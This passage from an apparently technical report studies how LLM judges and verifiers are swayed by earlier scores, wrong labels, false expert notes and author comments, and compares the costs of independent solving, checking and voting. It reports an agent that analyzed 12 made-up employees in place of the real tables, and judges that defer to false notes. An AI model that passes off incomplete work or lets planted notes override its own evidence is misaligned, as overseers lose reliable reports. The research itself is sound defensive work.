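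Dang and colleagues tried to do so in a smaller experiment with Gemini 3 Flash and 73 extracted claims. The system proved or disproved 30 of them in a fresh context, and 25 when it also saw the original problem and two earlier attempts. They stress that 20 of the 30 successes disappeared with the added material. However, 15 claims that had failed in the fresh context now succeeded, and a split of 20 to 15 could easily be chance. The longer prompt may also have made the task harder regardless of its content, and no run tested this by adding neutral text of the same length. A success meant only that the grader accepted the proof, which could still be wrong.

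Other attempts at the problem can also make a grader more lenient. On 1,000 solutions that people had graded, the system's strict grader passed 17.2% of the poor ones and failed 26.1% of the good ones. When it also saw three of the system's own attempts, it passed 26.9% of the poor ones and failed 8.8% of the good ones. With these attempts, its grades were closer to the human grades overall, but the strict version worked better inside the system, where a wrongly rejected proof gets another round.

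### Earlier scores and verdicts

Developers often leave an earlier score in the prompt when a model revises its work. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect of such scores in 192,000 attempted evaluations. Random failing scores lowered the marks given by seven of the eight judges, and because many of the texts were close to the pass mark, this also changed decisions. Acceptance fell by 22 percentage points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. The average effect was smallest on code reviews and largest on factual answers.

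The researchers tried two extra instructions with GPT-4.1 on one summary. One told the judge to analyze each criterion separately before scoring, and the other told it to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers.

| Instruction | Score without earlier information | Score with it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
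| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the shift. The step-by-step analysis raised the score only when there was no earlier information, which widened the gap. The warning raised both scores by similar amounts.

They also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 items from a company's system for checking whether message campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted the items into three categories, and an older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it did, a reduction of 48%.

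The other 219 items were used to test whether a wrong label could spoil a correct judgment. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of them correctly without a label, but it switched to the supplied wrong label on 17 of those (10%). The warning did help here. With it, GPT-4.1 switched on only 7 of 163 correct judgments (4%), and its overall accuracy was the same with and without the label. A warning is therefore worth testing if the system can't remove the old verdict, but removing the verdict is more reliable.

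Every earlier score in these experiments was a failing one, and every label was wrong, so the experiments measure the harm an earlier verdict can do but not how often a correct one would have helped.

### Judges that can run tools

A judge that can run code and inspect files should have less reason to rely on anyone's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judges on five sets of agent tasks, including database work and software repairs. Each judge first assessed a task three times without a hint, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. It then assessed the task three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion.

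When a judge's verdict had been correct, the note was false, and it overturned up to 40% of these verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks.

In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the records, checked their fields and concluded that the work was correct. When it was given the false note, it made the same checks and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates" success. It then marked the work as a failure, adding, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

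This kind of deference accounted for 67% of the harmful changes by one Claude judge and 75% of those by the other. The other two judges more often invented a reason or stopped looking too soon. In another database task, an agent had analyzed 12 made-up employees instead of the roughly 300,000 in the real tables. A judge discovered this by counting the real records, and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When told that the work was complete, the same judge looked only at the 12-row table and gave it a 95.

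Telling a judge to investigate more may not solve the problem. For the Claude judges, longer investigations were associated with slightly more harmful changes, although this may be because harder cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted how many correct verdicts the note made wrong and how many wrong verdicts it corrected.

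| Remedy | Correct verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Tell the judge not to rely on earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Require evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Add guidance drawn from past judging | 8% | 13% |
| Audit failing verdicts in a second pass | 16% | 29% |

The simple instruction prevented the most harm, but it also prevented more than half of the useful corrections. About a third of the useful corrections came from better investigation. In the rest, the judge reached the right verdict without better grounds for it.

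Whether to show the judge an earlier review depends on how often the reviewer is right. If the judge alone is right 80% of the time, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then in 100 cases the reviewer will be right and the judge wrong in 18, and the reverse will be true in 8. At the rates in the table's first row, showing the review would correct about 5 of the judge's verdicts and make 1 or 2 correct ones wrong. With a reviewer who is right only half the time, it would correct 3 and make 7 wrong. Under these assumptions, showing the review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more than about 71% of the time. The instruction not to rely on reviews limits the damage from a poor reviewer but loses much of the benefit of a good one.

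### The author's name and confidence

An author's comments on its solution can also mislead a judge, even when they are honest. Dang and colleagues examined a wrong olympiad solution whose author admitted it was incomplete and listed two results it had proved. A grader from the earlier proof system accepted the solution in 6 of 20 attempts, apparently because it checked the two results but not whether they solved the original problem. When the researchers deleted the admission and the list, the grader accepted it in none of 20. This is only one solution, but it suggests that developers should remove such comments before grading and keep them for a person to read.

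Most evidence on stated confidence comes from notes about the work. Brown and colleagues varied the wording of their false note and found that "definitely" had more effect than "likely" or "might". A note from a supposed expert had more effect than one from another AI judge. Even a note from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the work overturned roughly one in ten correct verdicts.

Naming a source without giving its opinion had almost no effect in that experiment. But Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which agreement with the same text fell from 95% to 15% when its stated source changed. Since names may affect the verifier in some settings, removing them is safer.

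Hiding the author's identity from the verifier discards evidence, because a model with a good record is more likely to be right. But the verifier doesn't need this evidence, because the system can take the record into account after the verdict, as in the earlier formula for a mismatch.

### What the verifier loses

Hiding the reasoning makes it harder to find where a solution went wrong. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a verifier that converts a solution into a structured form and checks each step. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in worked solutions, it accepted 9.7% of the wrong solutions and rejected 11.4% of the right ones. It couldn't check a bare answer, and it needs more computation for solutions with more steps.

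A judge that can't solve the problem may also reject correct answers if it doesn't see the reasoning behind them. In Tu and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B rejected 24% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, and almost none when it also saw the reasoning. But with the reasoning, it accepted 87% of the wrong answers, up from 40%, although there were only about 30 wrong answers.

Some requirements concern the method as well as the result. In the customer-record task, the agent had to add all the records with one command instead of 200 separate ones. The finished database looks the same either way, so the judge must see a log of the agent's actions to check which method it used, but still doesn't need the agent's claim of success.

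### An order of disclosure

The procedure below shows the verifier the question first and adds other material gradually, so the developer can see which piece changed the verdict. Researchers have mostly tested the methods it combines separately, and the full sequence still needs testing.

1. **Show the question alone.** The verifier solves it as in the commit-first procedure, and the system saves the answer. For open-ended work, have the verifier list what a good submission must contain.
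2. **Compare the final answer.** A program records a match or a mismatch. For many tasks with short answers, a match is enough to stop.
3. **Check separate claims.** If the answers differ, or the work has no short answer, use one call to extract the claims it depends on. Turn each into an open question and answer it in a new conversation, without the rest of the submission. Record which claims fail.
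4. **Show the reasoning.** First remove the author's name, closing summary and statements of confidence. Ask the verifier to identify the first faulty step or say that it found none, then record its verdict.
5. **Show earlier reviews last, if at all.** Include them only if the reviewer has a good record on similar work. Ask the verifier to test the specific problems that the review mentions, and record any new evidence along with the final verdict.

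As in the test for anchoring, each verdict should come from a new conversation. The system keeps the record and compares the verdicts.

A later verdict should replace an earlier one only if it points to something that a person or program can confirm, such as a failed test or an incorrect line. Asking for a reason isn't enough. One of Brown and colleagues' judges justified lowering a score by saying that two text-editing commands weren't meaningful, although the task didn't require them to be.

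You can find out which stages are worthwhile by running the procedure on a sample with known answers and counting, at each stage, the wrong verdicts that become right and the right ones that become wrong. A piece of information is better left out if it spoils more verdicts than it corrects.

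## What independent solving costs and when it is worth paying

Solving the question before seeing a candidate answer usually takes more computation than any other way to check a single answer. Checking several candidates for the same question takes less computation per answer, because the verifier can solve the question once and compare every candidate with that solution.

### The break-even point

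Suppose solving a question takes *s* tokens, checking a shown candidate takes *v*, and matching two answers takes *m*. With *N* candidates, checking each one takes *Nv* tokens in total, while solving once and matching every candidate to that solution takes *s* + *Nm*. The table uses *s* = 8,000, *v* = 2,000 and *m* = 100.

| Candidates | Check each one | Solve once and match | Solve three times and match |
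|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 8,100 | 24,100 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 8,400 | 24,400 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 24,500 |
| 13 | 26,000 | 9,300 | 25,300 |

Solving costs four times as much for one candidate and becomes cheaper from five. In general, *k* independent solutions cost less than checking each candidate when

N > ks / (v − m).

Repeating the check removes its token savings in the same way. Five checks of one candidate use 10,000 tokens, more than solving the problem once.

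When independent solving becomes worthwhile depends mostly on how long a check is, and some developers keep checks short by telling the verifier not to solve the problem. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline prompt with the instruction "do not re-solve unless a single local derivation is trivially needed". The prompt also forbids a fresh full solution when the candidate's reasoning is wrong. It doesn't explain why, but these rules are probably meant to save tokens and keep the verifier looking for a faulty step. The baseline used about 2,560 tokens per check, while a more thorough verifier, trained to check in stages and run Python, used 8,349. When the verifiers chose among 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, the thorough one raised accuracy from 72.4% to 79.0%.

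Checking a solution can also take more computation than writing one. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that checking 32 competition solutions once each took about one and a half times as much computation as writing them. At that ratio, solving the problem independently takes less computation than checking even one candidate.

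Token counts are only a rough guide to cost and time. Providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, and a larger verifier costs more per token. Blind solving can save time because it can run while the author model is still working, but a check that shows the verifier the proposed answer has to wait for that answer.

### What the candidate adds

If the verifier solves the problem anyway, the system could return the verifier's answer and ignore the candidate. With one candidate and one solution, checking whether they match never improves on this. The choice between them matters only when they differ, and then always choosing the verifier's answer gives the verifier's accuracy, while always choosing the candidate gives the accuracy of the model that wrote it. The comparison only helps identify which answers deserve more trust and which need more work.

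That information can still be valuable. In the earlier example, two models that are each right 80% of the time and never give the same wrong answer agree on 64% of questions. If the system draws a third, equally accurate solution only when they differ, it gets two matching answers on 89.6% of questions, all of them correct. Always drawing three solutions and taking a majority vote would give the same result, but this method uses an average of 2.36 solutions per question because it stops when the first two agree.

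The proposed answer matters more when the task is to judge that particular answer, as in grading or training. It also matters when the model that wrote it is stronger than the verifier, or when the user needs something besides the final answer, such as an explanation or a program.

When the verifier is much stronger than the author, it can do better by solving the problem itself than by checking the author's answer. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, gpt-oss-120b chose among four answers from much smaller models. On questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, this gave 36.7% accuracy, compared with 24.0% for a majority vote. But half of the test questions were altered ones that the researchers had kept only if gpt-oss-120b solved them without help. If it could solve those again, it would score at least 50% by answering the questions itself. The researchers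 did not test gpt-oss-120b answering on its own, or a vote over eight answers.

### Spending the same budget on votes

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared checking with majority voting at equal cost. If a system writes *S* solutions and checks each one *V* times, and a check is *λ* times as long as a solution, the cost in solutions is

C = S(1 + λV).

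When each check is twice as long as a solution, generating eight solutions and checking each one 32 times takes as much compute as generating 520 solutions. Earlier studies compared methods using the same number of solutions but didn't count the compute used for checking, which made checking look efficient.

In these experiments, the model that wrote the solutions also checked them, either as it was or after being fine-tuned for checking. The table shows how much more computation checking needed than voting.

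| Model and test | To match voting | To reach the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to check, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to check, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Voting did better than checking on small computation budgets, but it stopped improving at around 128 solutions for the Llama-8B model. Checking offered a way to use more computation only after that point. Its gains were largest on hard problems, and fine-tuning the checker cut the computation it needed to as little as a sixteenth. The MATH test had only 128 problems, so the 1.7% gain is about two problems.

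Two later findings favor checking. Montgomery and colleagues replaced the written check with a small trained model that reads a solution and returns only a score. Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the compute used to write them. On AIME 2025, choosing the solution with the highest score gave 60.8% accuracy, below the 66.6% from voting, but combining scores with votes gave 69.1%. That test has only 30 problems, although the combined method also made small gains on three other tests.

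The other finding is that a checker stronger than the model that wrote the answers can be reliable enough to overrule a majority vote. *Verification Beats Voting* measures a checker by its true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate, which is how many times as likely it is to approve a right answer as a wrong one. On problems based on GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. A checker therefore needs a ratio of about 32 to justify choosing the single-vote answer. The ratio was 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b but only 1.6 for the small models checking their own answers, and letting the small models overrule the vote lowered their accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

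In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) found a similar weakness in small models. Counting votes among eight answers scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on two mathematics tests than having a 1.5B model pick one of them. For a 7B model, the differences were only 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. Another method had the model retry whenever it judged its answer wrong, but the 1.5B model approved every answer and never retried.

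A much more elaborate check may not beat voting either. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites an answer as separate steps and has other models judge them. It wrote 44,761 tokens per problem, against 5,284 for one solution. On GPQA science questions, it accepted 35% of answers, and 87.6% of those were right. A vote over eight solutions, which accepted only the answers with the strongest agreement, also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The confidence interval for the 4.8-point difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so we can't tell from this result which method is better.

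*V1* (2026) points out that voting needs answers that can match, so it doesn't work for most code or proofs. *V1* has the model compare solutions in pairs, which worked better than scoring them one at a time for the same total budget. For proofs, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared two methods that each used about 128,000 tokens per proof. Taking a vote over repeated judgments caught 41.4% of wrong proofs, while splitting each proof into parts, proposing specific errors and testing each proposal caught 86.2%. Both methods were allowed to reject at most 5% of correct proofs.

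### Reusing the candidates' reasoning

Solving a problem afresh discards the work already done on it. In *ReSolve*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested reusing that work on 130 competition problems. Qwen3-4B wrote four solutions to each problem. If all the finished answers agreed, the system accepted that answer. Otherwise, the same model read the solutions and wrote a new one, repeating this up to three times. The researchers ran the experiment twice with new solutions.

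| Method | Right answers, first run | Right answers, second run |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh solution | 82 | 80 |
| Vote over four | 91 | 92 |
| Vote over eight | 94 | 96 |
| ReSolve | 100 | 99 |

ReSolve clearly beat a vote over the same four solutions. Its lead over a vote of eight solutions could be due to chance, but it used 46–47% fewer tokens. In the first run, reading and extending the existing solutions took only 6.4% as many tokens as writing them.

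The reasoning itself helped the model. When Yang and colleagues showed it only the final answers and vote counts, it got 93 problems right instead of 100 and used more tokens. On an earlier set of 160 problems, the model got 126 right when it reread the solutions to the disputed problems and 119 when it solved those problems afresh, though the prompts also differed in wording.

These results are compatible with the evidence that a visible candidate misleads the verifier, because ReSolve shows the model several solutions that disagree or never reached an answer. The model therefore has no single answer to accept. In the first run, three of ReSolve's nine corrections came from problems on which none of the four solutions had finished.

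Cases where the answers agree are riskier. In the first run, the finished answers agreed on 86 problems but were wrong on 12 of them. An extra check that read the solutions corrected none of these 12 errors. Adding four more independent solutions didn't change the vote's result on those problems either, but they could hardly outvote the four that already agreed.

ReSolve saved tokens but was not faster. On disputed problems, it typically took 18% longer than the vote over eight solutions, because it can't start rereading until the first solutions are finished. These times did not come from a controlled test.

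### When not to solve

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (2026) gives an extreme example, an algebra problem whose answers a program can check in about a millisecond. A GPT model worked on it for about two and a half hours, at an estimated cost of $5, and got the wrong answer.

A filled-in Sudoku grid, a factorization and a program with good tests can likewise be checked quickly without solving the problem again. Comparing a proposed answer with an independent solution also fails on puzzles with more than one valid solution. A quick check must be complete, though. Kawada and Kellis note that a proposed reading frame, a stretch of DNA that could code for a protein, can pass several quick tests but fail a longer scan. Tests for code can also miss the one case that a program gets wrong, as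 in Gozel's interval task.

Solving independently is also a poor choice when the verifier can't solve the problem but may still be able to check an answer. On the reading-frame task, models almost never produced a correct answer, but several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones.

Repeating a long agent task takes a lot of compute, and the results are hard to compare. If an agent uses two million tokens to change a large program, an independent attempt may use as many and produce a different program that works equally well. Repeating the work can also have side effects, such as sending the same email twice. It is usually better to test the finished result, check the log for required or forbidden actions, and independently solve only the decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

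### Cheaper substitutes

A developer can check every answer with the candidate shown and also solve a random tenth of the questions blind. At the token counts above, this averages 2,810 tokens per answer, compared with 8,100 for solving every question blind. The developer can then estimate how many wrong answers are passing, but most individual errors stay in place. If 10 of 100 sampled answers are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 5% and 18%.

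**Solving only the doubtful cases** takes an average of 2,000 + 0.25 × 8,100, or 4,025 tokens per answer, if a first check sends a quarter of answers to be solved. Doubtful cases are hard to identify because an anchored verifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Signals that don't depend on its verdict are safer, such as disagreement among candidates or a solution that was cut off, but they can also miss errors. On the engineering exam in *Verification Beats Voting*, 46.2% of the answers on which all four samples agreed were wrong.

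*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested selective checking with Qwen3-4B. The model could see its own solution while reviewing it, so the experiment shows how to choose which cases to check but doesn't test independent solving.

| Method on MATH500 | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| First solution, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| Review every solution | 75.5% | 8,125 |
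| Review 48% of solutions | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| First solution, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |

Selective checking did about as well as checking everything and turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. On GSM8K, reviewing solutions that had already finished lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. Giving the author model more tokens provided most of the benefit of selective checking at a lower cost, so a developer should give it enough tokens before adding a verifier.

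The verifier can work out only the decisive step, the claim or calculation in dispute, as in the bee problem. This takes much less work than a full solution but misses errors elsewhere.

A program can substitute a proposed root into an equation, recompute a total or run a test suite using almost no compute. The developer should try this first because it avoids anchoring and most of the computation that independent solving requires.

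### Choosing a method

The table below combines these considerations. The limit of five candidates comes from the token costs used earlier, so a developer should replace it with one based on measured costs.

| Candidates per question | Can the verifier solve it? | Ease of checking | Cost of a missed error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Either | A program can check it fully | Any | Run the program |
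| One to four | Usually | About as hard as solving | Low | Check the shown candidate and solve a sample |
| One to four | Usually | About as hard as solving | High | Solve without seeing the candidate |
| Five or more | Usually | About as hard as solving | Low | Solve once and match every candidate |
| Five or more | Usually | About as hard as solving | High | Solve at least twice and use the result only if the solutions agree |
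| Any number | Rarely | Much easier than solving | Any | Check the shown candidate, with a person reviewing costly cases |
| Any number | Rarely | About as hard as solving | Any | Use a stronger model, a trusted reference answer or a person |

For a single candidate, the choice between checking and solving depends on the harm a missed error does. Let *e* be the share of candidates that are wrong, and let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the false-positive rates of shown-candidate checking and blind solving. If both methods reject about the same number of right answers, each extra error that solving catches costs

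(s + m − v) / (e × (f₁ − f₂)) tokens.

Suppose a tutoring service checks each mathematics answer before showing it to a student, and 10% of the answers are wrong. The verifier accepts 30% of the wrong answers when it sees them from the start, but only 2% when it solves the problem before seeing the answer. Solving first uses an extra 6,100 tokens per answer and catches 2.8 more errors per 100 answers. That is about 218,000 tokens per additional error caught, or about $2.18 at $10 per million tokens. The service might decide that preventing an occasional wrong homework answer isn't worth that much and solve only a sample of the problems, but $2.18 would be a small price for preventing an error in a medication dose.

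In the second case, a team wants to train a model on 5,000 problems that have no answer key. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the verifier can solve 90% of the problems. Checking all eight solutions would take the verifier 16,000 tokens per problem, while solving the problem once and comparing the eight answers with its own would take 8,800. But the verifier's own answer would be wrong on 10% of the problems, and training would then penalize every correct answer to them.

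Solving each problem twice takes 16,800 tokens, 5% more than checking all eight solutions. The team can then leave out problems where the verifier's two answers differ. If the errors were independent and two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, the team would keep about 82% of the problems, and fewer than 1% of those would have a wrong standard. The real share with a wrong standard will be higher because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The team should therefore have a person check a sample of the problems it keeps, or use a different model for the second solution.
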